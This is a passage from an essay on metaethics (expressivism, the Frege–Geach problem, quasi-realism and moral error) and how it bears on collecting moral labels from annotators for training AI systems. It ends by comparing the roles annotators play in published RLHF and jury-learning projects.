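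Most expressivists have therefore added a second attitude, often called tolerance, and said that Jon tolerates lying. Schroeder asks why it should be inconsistent to disapprove of an act and tolerate it. Intending to go to the party conflicts with intending not to go because these are the same kind of attitude towards two incompatible things. Disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes towards the same thing, and saying that they conflict by definition does not explain why they do. The problem also grows with more complex sentences, because "Lying is wrong and stealing is wrong" seems to require yet another attitude, its negation another, and so on without end.

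An expressivist can fairly reply that cognitivists need an assumption too, that believing a claim conflicts with believing its denial. But the cognitivist's single assumption about belief covers every sentence in the language, whereas this kind of expressivist needs a new assumption for each new construction.

### Gibbard's worlds and plans

Gibbard's solution begins with an imaginary person who has an opinion on every factual matter and a plan for every situation that could arise (Morton, *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*). We can represent this person by a pair (w, h), where w is a complete way the world might be and h is a complete plan. Ordinary people have not decided everything, so many pairs remain open to them. The meaning of a sentence is given by the set of pairs that someone who accepts it can leave open.

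The set for "not P" contains all the pairs outside P's set. The set for "P and Q" contains the pairs in both sets, and the set for "if P, then Q" leaves out only the pairs that are in P's set but not in Q's. An argument is valid if every pair that belongs to all its premises' sets also belongs to its conclusion's set.

In the little brother example, "wrong" can be read as "ruled out by the plan", leaving the facts aside for now. A plan can rule out both lying and getting your brother to lie, only lying, only getting your brother to lie, or neither. "Lying is wrong" leaves the plans that rule out both and those that rule out only lying. The conditional removes the plans that rule out only lying. Every remaining plan rules out getting your brother to lie, which is the conclusion.

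Because each pair contains a world as well as a plan, a sentence can combine moral and factual claims. "Either the couple agreed to share their phones or reading the messages was wrong" rules out only the pairs in which the couple had no agreement and the plan permits reading the messages in that case.

According to Schroeder, this describes what expressivists want without supplying it. The set for "Lying is not wrong" specifies the state that the sentence expresses only as whatever state conflicts with thinking that lying is wrong. It doesn't specify what that state is, explain why the two conflict or show that any such state exists, just as describing a key as whatever opens a certain door doesn't show that there is such a key.

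He also argues that Gibbard's version fails by its own assumptions. The simplified example allows plans that merely permit lying, but Gibbard's complete planners are never indifferent between doing something and not doing it. A planner who does not rule out lying must therefore rule out not lying, which makes "Lying is not wrong" the same thought as "Not lying is wrong". James Dreier proposed letting the planners be indifferent. Expressivists would then have to explain how being indifferent differs from being undecided, and Gibbard would lose an assumption he uses elsewhere to argue that normative terms pick out natural properties.

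### Schroeder's "being for"

Schroeder's own solution, in *Being For* (2008), is to split disapproval into a general positive attitude, being for, and what that attitude is directed at, blaming. On this view, "Lying is wrong" expresses being for blaming people for lying. The split provides the missing place for "not". If Jon does not think that lying is wrong, he is not for blaming people for it. If he thinks that lying is not wrong, he is for *not* blaming people for it. If he thinks that not lying is wrong, he is for blaming people for not lying.

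Being for works like intention, in that it is inconsistent to be for two incompatible things. "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" now conflict because nobody can both blame and not blame people for lying. Complex sentences express the same attitude. Line 2 of the brother argument expresses being for a disjunction: either not blaming people for lying, or blaming them for getting their brothers to lie. Nobody can do that while also blaming people for lying and not blaming them for getting their brothers to lie, so being for all three is inconsistent. A single assumption about one attitude explains all these inconsistencies, which the appeal to tolerance could not do.

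The solution also has problems. Beddor (2022), in *Noncognitivism Without Expressivism*, considers a similar account based on praise, and gives the example of Cara, who does not care whether people give to charity. On that account she must want people not to praise giving, but it seems she could be just as indifferent to what they praise. Similarly, someone who thinks lying is not wrong might not care whether others blame people for it.

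Sentences that mix moral and factual claims, which Gibbard's pairs handle easily, raise a further problem. To give such sentences a single kind of meaning, Schroeder has to treat ordinary belief as a form of being for as well, so that believing that grass is green is being for proceeding as if it is. That is a lot to accept about ordinary belief for the sake of a theory about moral language. It also blurs the contrast between sentences that express beliefs and sentences that express other attitudes, which Schroeder himself uses to define expressivism, according to Mabrito's (2009) review of *Being For*. Schroeder built the theory partly to find out what expressivists would have to accept, and he doubts that expressivism could be true.

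Others are more hopeful. Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, thinks that Gibbard and Blackburn have answered the objections about embedded sentences, although he raises a different one. *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* accepts conflicts between different attitudes and explains the meaning of moral words by the attitudes we can infer from their use. Beddor keeps the expressivists' psychology but gives up their theory of language. He thinks that a moral belief is a desire-like state, but that a moral sentence describes how things stand by a standard that the context supplies, so it can have an ordinary logic. This view could appeal to someone modelling labels, since whether the labels record attitudes depends more on the annotators' psychology than on the theory of meaning. However, they would then have to say which standard the context of an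 annotation form supplies.

### What logic asks of a set of labels

The same mistake about "not" appears in some labelling forms. If a form has a single box marked "tick if wrong", an annotator leaves it empty when she thinks the act is permissible, but also when she can't decide or has skipped the item. If a developer records every empty box as a lack of disapproval, the data cannot distinguish annotators who would defend the act from those who have no view of it. A form with two boxes, "wrong" and "not wrong", is better. But it would be a mistake to describe a six-to-four split on that form as six people who disapprove and four who do not, because the four's answer conflicts with the six's. With a third box for "undecided", people without a view would not have to invent one.

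Labels on different items also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a hundred annotators label the three lines of the brother argument. Ninety accept that lying is wrong and ninety accept the conditional, but only thirty say that getting your brother to lie is wrong, while seventy tick "not wrong". At least eighty people accepted both premises, so at least fifty of them rejected a conclusion they were committed to. The count is the same whether the labels express beliefs or attitudes. Even Ayer, who thought that nobody could argue about basic values, held that people with given moral principles must react to certain things in a certain way to be consistent.

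The problem does not show up in a bare list of favourings. A preference model can reproduce the 90, 90 and 30 per cent exactly by giving each of the three items its own strength. It treats the conditional as one more thing that people like or dislike, with no connection to its parts. Such a model is therefore not yet an expressivist model of moral judgment, even if every label does express an attitude.

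Gibbard's sets suggest how a better model might work. Each annotator would have a hidden set of plans that she has not ruled out. She would tick "wrong" if every plan in the set rules out the act and "not wrong" if every plan permits it, and otherwise she would be undecided. The same set would determine her answers to complex items. Since real annotators make slips, the model would also need an error rate, and some ticks would then count as mistakes about what the annotator's own attitudes imply. This makes it similar to a belief-report model, except that each annotator has her own hidden state and there need not be one correct answer for all of them.

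Expressivism also does not make the hidden state an ordinary preference, since preferring one option to another is only one of the attitudes a moral judgment might express. An annotator may strongly want to read her partner's messages, and prefer a world in which she does, while accepting a norm that condemns it. If her label expresses acceptance of the norm, a model that predicts what she would choose for herself will get the label wrong. An expressivist can also claim that moral attitudes are a special kind of preference, but that claim needs its own argument.

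A moral label may also express a belief. Michael Ridge's *ecumenical expressivism*, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its original form, says that "Lying is wrong" expresses both disapproval of acts with a certain property and a belief that lying has that property. The property can differ from person to person. One annotator may disapprove of whatever breaks a trust and another of whatever causes distress, so both may tick "wrong" for reading a partner's messages while holding different beliefs about the act. If they learn that the partner never found out and was never upset, only the second has a reason to change her label. Ridge can explain the brother argument through the logic of the beliefs, without a special logic of attitudes. But to predict new labels, a developer would have to learn which property each annotator disapproves of and how strongly.

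An example from Beddor suggests that annotators' labels on particular cases can reveal their values more accurately than their own descriptions of those values. Ana cares only about promoting wellbeing, but her psychoanalyst has convinced her that she cares only about possessions. On her way home she sees a child drowning in a pond. She could easily save the child, but doing so would ruin her clothes. In Beddor's view, Ana believes that she ought to save the child, because her moral beliefs depend on what she desires, not on what she thinks she desires. Her labels on particular cases would show her concern for wellbeing, even though she would report a love of possessions on a questionnaire about her values.

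## Quasi-realism: how an attitude can be mistaken

Ana was mistaken about what she cares about. A further question is whether people can be wrong to care about something. Ordinary moral talk assumes that they can. People say they used to be wrong about how to treat animals, and that they may be wrong about something else now. Ayer thought it made no sense to ask which side was right in a dispute about basic values. Simon Blackburn thinks it does, and that expressivists can say so sincerely. He called the project of showing this *quasi-realism*.

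Blackburn (2002) explains the name in *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*. When people moralise they express attitudes and put pressure on one another's plans and conduct, but they talk as if there were a moral reality, hence the "quasi". J. L. Mackie thought this way of talking was an error. Blackburn replied, "The talk is okay, it is the philosopher who is wrong." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* calls quasi-realism a programme rather than a position, because quasi-realists start without moral facts and try to earn the right to talk as realists do.

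### From disapproval to truth

*Minimalism about truth* is the view that calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim. To judge it true that grass is green is just to judge that grass is green. *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) applies this view to expressivism. If "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing, so do "It is true that stealing is wrong", "It is a fact that stealing is wrong" and "Stealing has the property of being wrong". To call the claim false is to judge that stealing is not wrong, so expressivists can explain moral falsehood if they can explain "not". Explaining "not" is part of the Frege–Geach problem. And if a belief is simply a judgment that can be true or false, moral judgments are beliefs.

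A quasi-realist can therefore agree with cognitivists that moral judgments are beliefs and can be true, but she explains this differently. Her explanation starts with disapproval and uses a very thin notion of truth to show how moral judgments can count as beliefs.

Minimalism alone doesn't explain why people think that some things would be wrong whatever anyone thought of them. "Reading a partner's messages would be wrong even if we all approved of it" looks like a claim about a moral fact that exists independently of our attitudes. Blackburn reads it as a moral claim. The speaker imagines a world in which everyone, herself included, approves of snooping, and she condemns snooping there too, because she judges that world by the attitudes she has now, not those she would have in it. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, describes the attitude as disapproval of doing the thing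 in circumstances in which we do not disapprove of it. Most dislikes don't extend to circumstances in which we lack them. Someone who hates coriander usually has no objection to eating it in a world where she loves the taste.

If we ask the speaker what makes snooping wrong, she will mention the breach of trust, not her own disapproval. This is how the quasi-realist avoids subjectivism, which seems to imply that snooping would stop being wrong if the speaker stopped disapproving of it.

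### Doubting one's own values

Minimalism also provides a quick account of error. If stealing isn't wrong, anyone who judges it wrong is mistaken, and otherwise she is not. That tells us very little, but Bex-Priestley points out that the corresponding account of a mistake about the colour of grass is no more informative. The account is enough for calling other people mistaken, but it doesn't explain what someone is thinking when she says "I think stealing is wrong, but I might be mistaken". If she said the same about the colour of grass, she would be worried that her belief did not match the grass. But disapproval has the opposite direction of fit, so her worry about stealing must be about something else.

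Blackburn's answer, in *Ruling Passions*, starts from qualities he admires in people who form opinions: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He sees that other people form bad opinions because they lack some of these, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when he doubts one of his own moral opinions, he is worrying that it comes from such a defect and that he would give it up if he improved. An annotator who ticks "not wrong" for reading a partner's messages might admit that she has never imagined someone reading hers. If she also admires impartiality, she might suspect that she is judging the practice leniently because she does it herself.

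She has to use some of her values to examine the others, since admiring imagination or impartiality is itself an attitude. Blackburn compares this to standing on one part of a boat while inspecting the rest, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath.

The people she admires may have ideals of their own. Bex-Priestley imagines someone whose ideal judge is Irene. Irene might admire Jon and think she could do better herself, and Jon might admire Karen. If the chain ends with Edna, who would not change anything about herself, then to doubt a judgment is to think that Edna might reject it. If the chain never ends or goes in a circle, all the judges may still agree after some point. The claim is only that the best judges believe what is true, not that snooping is wrong because Edna condemns it. But different people's chains may end with different judges, who may disagree.

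### Egan's objection

The philosopher Andy Egan used this possibility against Blackburn in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007). He grants that Blackburn can explain many of our concerns about moral error, but argues that Blackburn can't explain the concern that we might be *fundamentally* mistaken. He calls a belief *stable* if no change the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. A fundamental error is a stable but mistaken belief.

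Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, notes that Egan leaves it unclear when the believer has to endorse the changes. She might endorse them all now, all at the end, or each one as it happens. Ridge chooses the last reading, because someone whose belief is stable in that sense cannot rationally abandon it.

Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula shows what a fundamental error might look like. This Caligula aims only to make others suffer as much as possible, and his values fit together perfectly. No change that he would count as an improvement would lead him to think torture wrong. A quasi-realist can still call him mistaken, because she judges him by her standards and not by his. The difficulty comes when she considers her own case. Egan argues that the following three claims are inconsistent, and that she has to accept the third:

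1. *No smugness.* There is no kind of moral error that other people can make but that I can know a priori, without investigating myself or them, that I cannot make.
2. *Fundamental fallibility.* People's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
3. *First-person immunity.* I can know a priori that I am not fundamentally mistaken.

Egan argues that Blackburn's account of error implies a first-person immunity to a kind of moral error. On that account, if my belief is mistaken, some improving change would lead me to abandon it. No improving change would lead me to abandon a stable belief, so no belief of mine can be both stable and mistaken. I therefore can't be cut off from the moral truth, though Caligula can. Ridge adds that this immunity is hard even to make sense of, since every other quasi-realist can correctly infer that she has it too.

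### The replies

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had not shown that quasi-realists are committed to first-person immunity. "Improving change" can mean a change that *is* an improvement or one that I would *regard* as an improvement. Whether my belief is stable depends on the changes I would regard as improvements, even though whether it is mistaken depends on the changes that are improvements. Because I might fail to recognise an improvement, I could have a stable belief that is false. Blackburn still accepts that a belief is true if no genuine improvement would undermine it, because replacing a false belief with a true one would be an improvement.

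Blackburn's reply answers Egan's wording, and Ridge agrees that Egan runs the two meanings together, but the reply does not solve the underlying problem. Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn had not said what state of mind "I might be stably mistaken" expresses, which is what an expressivist needs to explain. The natural candidate is that I believe no change I consider an improvement would make me give up my view, but I also approve of some process of change that I think might make me give it up. Köhler considers this inconsistent, because the changes I approve of are the ones I consider improvements. He concludes that quasi-realists are still committed to first-person immunity. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, adds that Blackburn's reply makes his account circular, because it explains doubt as the worry that a belief would not survive improvement and then counts the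 removal of moral error as an improvement.

Ridge denies that the state of mind Köhler describes is inconsistent. I am confident that if I dropped my pen it would fall, but I have not completely ruled out that I will drop it and it will stay in the air. Similarly, I can think that my belief *would* survive every improvement while allowing that it *might* not. Ridge is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, and that even a moral saint would not tell him otherwise, but he gives some probability to the saint disagreeing.

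Egan's defenders could respond by strengthening the definition, so that a belief is stable only if no possible series of improvements could overturn it. Ridge accepts that someone certain her belief was stable in this sense could not coherently think it might be mistaken. But he thinks nobody should be that certain of any substantive moral belief, and that anyone who is would be smug whether or not she was an expressivist. His reply depends on degrees of confidence in moral claims, and he acknowledges assuming that expressivists can explain them.

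Bex-Priestley thinks the objection survives Ridge's reply. A judgment is stable if no possible series of changes that the person would endorse could lead her to give it up. Her judgment might be stable without her knowing it, and she can wonder what would follow if it were. On Blackburn's account of doubt, she can't coherently think that the judgment might be both stable and false. So she must accept that, necessarily, if her judgment is stable, it is true, which no realist would accept. Ridge does consider a person who asks whether she could be mistaken if she *became* that dogmatic, and he answers that she can criticise this imagined self by her present standards. But that doesn't help with a judgment that is already stable.

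Bex-Priestley accepts first-person immunity, so he has to give up one of Egan's other claims, and he rejects "no smugness". The alternative is to deny that stable beliefs can be mistaken, either because everyone would agree in the end or because Caligula's judgments are correct for Caligula, and he finds neither reason believable. His choice means that quasi-realism as Blackburn first conceived it fails, because expressivists have to accept a claim that realists can deny. He thinks little is lost. The expressivist can still doubt every one of her moral judgments, though she can't think that her false ones are beyond correction. She can also learn from experience that the people around her are no more cut off from the truth than she is.

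Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, also tries to soften the charge of smugness by asking what role this vice plays in moral conversations. He argues that a quasi-realist can show the same humility in a disagreement that she expects from others. This seems right about smugness in the ordinary sense, but it does not remove Egan's logical asymmetry.

We may be able to resist the asymmetry itself. Bex-Priestley assumes that each of us will defer to our ideal judges about what would be a further improvement. But suppose an annotator admires people who keep questioning their views, and suspects that any study she undertook would make her complacent before she reached the argument that ought to change her mind. Once complacent, she would see no need to go on, so her view would be stable on Ridge's reading, but it might still be mistaken by her present standards. This example gives some substance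 to Blackburn's distinction between what is an improvement and what she would regard as one. It doesn't help if she asks whether a view might be mistaken even though it would survive everything she now admires.

Beddor's reply does cover that case. He rejects an assumption that Egan shares with Blackburn, that doubting a moral belief means wondering whether it would survive improvement. On Beddor's account, "I might be mistaken" expresses uncertainty, in ethics as in any other subject. In his example, Ava has written a term paper arguing that eating meat is wrong, and she believes her conclusion but isn't certain of it. She can think that her belief might be mistaken even if it survived every improvement, because supposing that it survived doesn't make her certain that eating meat is wrong. On Blackburn's account, this thought is incoherent.

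Beddor can also give "might" the same meaning in all sentences. Mark Schroeder objected that Blackburn's account makes "It might not be wrong to eat meat" equivalent to "I might not disapprove of eating meat if I were an idealised agent". Yet expressivists deny that "It is not wrong to eat meat" is a claim about what the speaker would feel.

A drawback of Beddor's account is that he has to explain moral uncertainty without treating it as uncertainty about a moral fact. He suggests that Ava's confidence that eating meat is wrong is the degree to which she plans to blame people for it. Even supposing that her belief survived every improvement, she is not fully committed to blaming them. He compares her to someone who would still be torn between becoming a surgeon or a philosopher after learning everything about both careers. One objection is that a person could fully plan to blame meat eaters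 while being unsure that eating meat is wrong. Beddor doubts that this is clearly coherent, and adds that every expressivist account of moral belief has a similar problem. If expressivists can solve it, his is the best of these replies, because it lets the quasi-realist doubt her own deepest values in the same way she doubts anyone else's. Gamester stays closer to Blackburn in *Fallibility without Facts*. Inspired by the idea of instability, he develops a substantive theory of what makes a normative judgment incorrect, without assuming that such judgments represent facts.

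### Creeping minimalism

The more successful quasi-realism is, the harder it becomes to distinguish from realism. In 2004 James Dreier named this the problem of *creeping minimalism*. Once quasi-realists accept minimalist accounts of truth, fact, property and belief, they can assert all the sentences that realists once used to state their view. If this makes them realists, they may also face realists' problems, such as explaining how anyone could know about moral facts.

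Dreier looked for the difference in how the two sides explain moral thought. According to the summary of his proposal in the blog post *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, realists explain what it is to have a normative belief by appealing to normative facts and properties, while expressivists appeal to desire-like attitudes. Both can say that snooping is wrong, but only the realist needs its wrongness to explain what it is for an annotator to think so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes quasi-realists from realists by the quasi-realists' denial that moral facts are explanatory.

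Error theorists are a problem for Dreier's proposal, because they do without moral facts but are not expressivists. Defining expressivists as people who explain moral belief without the idea of representation has a different problem, because a thoroughgoing minimalist might explain every belief that way and would then count as an expressivist about every subject. Bex-Priestley instead distinguishes expressivists by the moral claims they are committed to, since he thinks only they have to accept that their stable judgments are true. If Beddor is right about doubt, expressivists don't have to accept this either, so it doesn't distinguish them from non-expressivists.

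Streumer starts from the realist side and argues that the remaining difference between expressivism and one kind of realism is unimportant. *Reductive realists* think that wrongness is a property we can also pick out with non-moral words. Streumer chooses the version that seems hardest to defend, on which wrongness is the property of being disapproved of by whoever uses the word "wrong". This is a form of subjectivism, so if Fred disapproves of lying and Susan does not, both seem to be right about whether lying is wrong. But most of us think that people can be mistaken about what is wrong, and that when two people's moral judgments conflict, at least one is mistaken.

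Streumer argues that reductive realists can accommodate these thoughts by copying the quasi-realists. A quasi-realist might say that "We can be mistaken about what is wrong" expresses approval of being willing to revise our disapproval in response to new information. A reductive realist can say that the sentence ascribes a property that things have when the user of the sentence has that same attitude. To prevent Fred and Susan from both being right, the reductive realist can add that the relevant "user" is whoever is assessing the judgment. When Fred assesses the two judgments, his is true and Susan's is false, and the reverse holds when Susan assesses them. Expressivism combined with minimalism has the same result.

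Streumer then imagines two communities whose members have the same attitudes and endorse the same moral sentences. Expressivism is true of one community and this reductive realism is true of the other. To find out which community she lives in, a member could ask people whether lying is wrong because they disapprove of it, but in both communities they would say no and mention something like the loss of trust. She could also check whether people act on their moral judgments, but any plausible quasi-realism allows that they sometimes don't, so the difference would probably be too small to notice. He suggests leaving the question to linguistics.

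Ana may be an exception. She falsely believes that she cares only about possessions, when she actually cares about wellbeing. If her moral judgments were beliefs about her own attitudes, we might expect them to follow that false belief, but Beddor thinks they follow her actual concern for wellbeing. So the two views may differ about people who misunderstand themselves. A reductive realist could reply, however, that Ana can recognise an act as wrong without recognising that its wrongness consists in her disapproving of it.

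Streumer also notes that realists who think moral properties are irreducible could turn his argument around and say that if the quasi-realist moves can make even subjectivism look respectable, something may be wrong with the moves. The strength of this response depends on whether the two communities lack anything. These realists would say that both lack a moral truth that holds from everyone's point of view.

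### When every annotator agrees

Suppose all ten annotators tick "not wrong" for reading a partner's messages, and the developer thinks they are mistaken. If she is a quasi-realist, she can say that the unanimous label is false and would still be false if she came to agree with it. In saying this, she is condemning the snooping that the annotators allow, not comparing their labels with an independent record.

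She can still give reasons. She might say that none of the ten had thought about how the partner would feel, and she could test this by asking them to think about it and then label the item again. If they changed their answers, she would have evidence that their first answers depended on a failure of imagination. But to call the change an improvement, she has to value imagination, and an annotator could disagree with that. She also has to consider whether the ten know something she doesn't, since she might be the one who is mistaken.

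A realist developer would do much the same. She has no answer key either, so she would have to rely on her own moral judgment to overrule the ten, but she would regard that judgment as evidence about a moral fact.

The quasi-realist can even use Dawid and Skene's model. A developer can run it without having any view about snooping, but if she calls the labels it infers morally correct, she is endorsing them and should be prepared to defend them on moral grounds.

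## A third answer: what matters is the role annotators are given

A developer who overrules ten unanimous annotators assumes that she is entitled to. Whether she is depends on why she asked them, and knowing whether their labels express beliefs or attitudes won't settle it. Coyne therefore distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. In *extension*, they stand in for the system's designers, who have no time to judge every case, and they should answer as the designers would. In *evidence*, they inform the designers about a fact or about what a community thinks. In *authority*, they decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population.

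Suppose the developer thinks it permissible to read a partner's messages, and six of her ten annotators label it "wrong". If their job is to extend her views, those six have failed to predict her view, and she can change their labels. If they are giving evidence about whether the practice is wrong, she has a reason to think again, though perhaps not a strong one. If they are giving evidence about what people think, she can record that opinion is divided and keep her own. If they have authority, she should train the system to treat the practice as wrong even if she still disagrees, much as citizens obey laws they voted against.

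Evidence from annotators gives designers a reason to believe something because of what the annotators know, whereas authority gives designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are. Being paid to fill in a form doesn't give anyone that authority. Coyne thinks annotators have it only if they are a random or representative group, like a small legislature, and the designers consent to be bound by their decisions. Coyne answers the objection that the designers set up the process and the annotators answer to them by comparing the annotators to independent agencies, which governments create and then leave alone. The comparison works only if the company also leaves the annotators alone, because an agency is merely advisory if a minister can quietly discard its rulings.

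### Recruiting, asking and counting

Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | Is agreement a sign of quality? | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes, above all agreement with the designers' own labels | A single verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, is this harmful? | Yes | A single verdict |
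| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would the community find this offensive? | No | The percentage giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | No | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Agreement is a good sign only when annotators are all trying to find the same answer. A survey of a divided community should show the division, which a single verdict would hide. Coyne uses Condorcet's jury theorem to defend a single verdict on factual questions, so the earlier worries about shared errors apply here too. He also distinguishes diversity from proportional representation. Someone whose former partner tracked her through her phone may see a harm that other people miss in reading someone else's messages. A small sample that mirrors the population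 may include nobody with her experience, so a developer looking for evidence about harm should seek out such people.

Instructions can also produce agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group was asked whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Pairs of its members agreed 73.9 per cent of the time, not much more than the 67 per cent or so expected if they had labelled at random in the same overall proportions. Another group was given detailed guidelines and asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and its members agreed 93.7 per cent of the time. This higher agreement is a success if the aim is extension, but it doesn't show that the guidelines are right about hate.

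The remaining group got the same question about criteria but only a short definition, and its members agreed 72.5 per cent of the time, no more than those reporting their feelings. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. Wording still matters to some degree, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback reflects the interface as well as people's preferences. But a developer who wants annotators to adopt a particular role probably has to explain it at some length.

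The advice to drop annotators who diverge from the designers also needs testing. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that their annotators chose the same summary as the researchers about 73 per cent of the time, and that leaving out the annotators with poorer agreement did not help. Even a designer who only wants annotators to reproduce her own judgments may do better to keep a careless one whose mistakes average out.

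### Three published projects

Coyne uses the roles to classify existing projects. His main example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, gave them written instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They screened candidates partly by comparing their labels with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent agreement. The researchers also decided which values took priority, telling annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

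Ouyang and colleagues say the model follows the preferences of the annotators first, then their own as researchers, then those of the customers whose requests supplied much of the data. Coyne quotes what they say about researchers as clear evidence of extension, but that is one part of their answer. The annotators agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so the researchers' instructions left much to individual judgment.

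Coyne's example of evidence is Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful", hoping to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". They selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for giving the expected labels. The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons. Chance agreement is 50 per cent, so this would have been a poor result if the aim had been extension.

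The case for reading this project as evidence is weaker than it first seems. Early on, a small crowd of roughly 20 people produced about 80 per cent of the data. Bai and colleagues also had practical reasons for not filtering workers by agreement. When they had workers review one another's conversations, those who raised harder topics often got lower agreement scores. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, and they discussed difficult cases with a select group over Slack, which Coyne himself thinks diluted the workers' independent judgment. Their stated aim was to test training techniques, so they may not have needed to decide what the workers' judgments were for.

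When annotators are asked only to judge whether an answer is harmless, one may guess at company policy, another may consult her conscience and a third may think of his neighbours. Coyne calls this fragmentation. Similar trouble arises when values conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. The best reply depends on whether the annotator cares most about accuracy, referring people to doctors or calming them down. They examined Anthropic's data and another safety dataset, and concluded that annotators had excessive discretion and often used it arbitrarily. They compare annotators to judges, who also weigh conflicting principles but work within a system of precedent and review. Without such a system, annotators can end up making decisions that nobody authorised.

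Coyne's example of authority is *jury learning*, a method for building classifiers from the labels of people who disagree. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained a model to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. Whoever runs the classifier then chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

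When 16 moderators of online communities designed juries in this way, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on an average of 13.6 per cent of comments. Whose labels count therefore makes a practical difference, and the changes were concentrated among comments that the original annotators had disagreed about.

However, jury learning does not meet Coyne's own conditions for authority. The jurors never see the comment, and the system only predicts what they would say. The person running the classifier chooses the jury's composition and can change it after seeing the verdicts. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could leave out a relevant group on purpose, and that a platform might use juries to evade blame. A legislature would have little independent authority if the government picked its members and estimated their votes. Jury learning would come closer to meeting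 Coyne's conditions if the affected community chose the jury, a possibility Gordon and colleagues also describe.

### Which roles can be combined

Coyne thinks extension and authority are inconsistent. Annotators with authority must be independent of the designers, but a designer who wants copies of her own judgments will select people who agree with her, train them on worked examples and overrule them when they disagree. A company that does this while announcing that the public decides claims a legitimacy it lacks. It may also appear to have passed on responsibility for harm when it has kept nearly all the control.

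Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because judging what the designers think is harmful is a different task from judging what is harmful. Coyne allows an exception when the designers themselves aim to track the facts or the community's views. The designers should then choose annotators who are good at that rather than annotators who think like them.

This exception covers more than Coyne admits. Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. Coyne takes this as a sign that an extension project was also treating annotators' judgments as evidence, and doubts that any workable mixture of the two explains it. But researchers who wanted their model to respect many groups' sensitivities, and knew they couldn't recognise all of them, would have had good reason to ask. Most developers would say they want to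 track what is really harmful, so the difference between extension and evidence lies mainly in whether the designer treats a disagreement as a reason to reconsider.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the political philosopher David Estlund. We have reason to respect a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random. The moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study also combined the two. Seven said they gave a group more or less say depending on its relevant knowledge or experience, and six mentioned whether the group was marginalised or had suffered historical harms.

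Since different questions call for different roles, Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and collecting labels for each in its own way. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives some support for this. Annotators agreed on 69.0 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.5 per cent for safety, but on only 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference. This shows that narrower questions get more uniform answers, but not that annotators were given the right role for either question, because by Coyne's account agreement is the wrong test for authority and for surveys of opinion.

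### Does the metaethical question come back?

Cognitivist and expressivist designers can both use annotators for extension. The cognitivist wants to copy her moral beliefs and the expressivist her attitudes, but both need annotators who can predict which label the designer would choose. An annotator who correctly predicts that she would label reading a partner's messages as wrong has a true belief about her, but he may see nothing wrong with it himself.

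Cognitivists and expressivists can also both collect evidence about a community, since even Ayer would agree that it is a fact that most people in some town disapprove of snooping. Both can accept authority too, because a cognitivist can think that a majority got a moral question wrong but had the right to decide it, and an expressivist can value a fair vote as a way to settle a clash of attitudes that argument has failed to settle. So developers have to make the decision Coyne identifies whatever they think moral judgments are.

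An error theorist can't use annotators as evidence about moral facts, because he thinks nothing is morally wrong. If six annotators ticked "wrong", Ayer could take that as a hint that he had missed some ordinary fact, such as that the partner had asked for privacy, but not as evidence about basic values. A quasi-realist can go further and call the disapproval of six thoughtful people evidence that snooping is wrong, though calling them thoughtful already partly expresses an attitude.

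Coyne says the choice of role depends mainly on the standard behind the question, and that this is "effectively a metaethical question". If the standard holds whatever anyone believes, as with a safe dose of a drug, annotators should usually give evidence about the facts. If a community's beliefs or values create the standard, as he thinks they do for offensiveness, annotators should give evidence about the community. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, he rules out the evidence role and leaves extension and authority. A developer has to decide which of these descriptions fits the wrongness of snooping before she recruits annotators. She can't settle this by pointing to persistent disagreement, because a realist can blame the disagreement on bias or ignorance.

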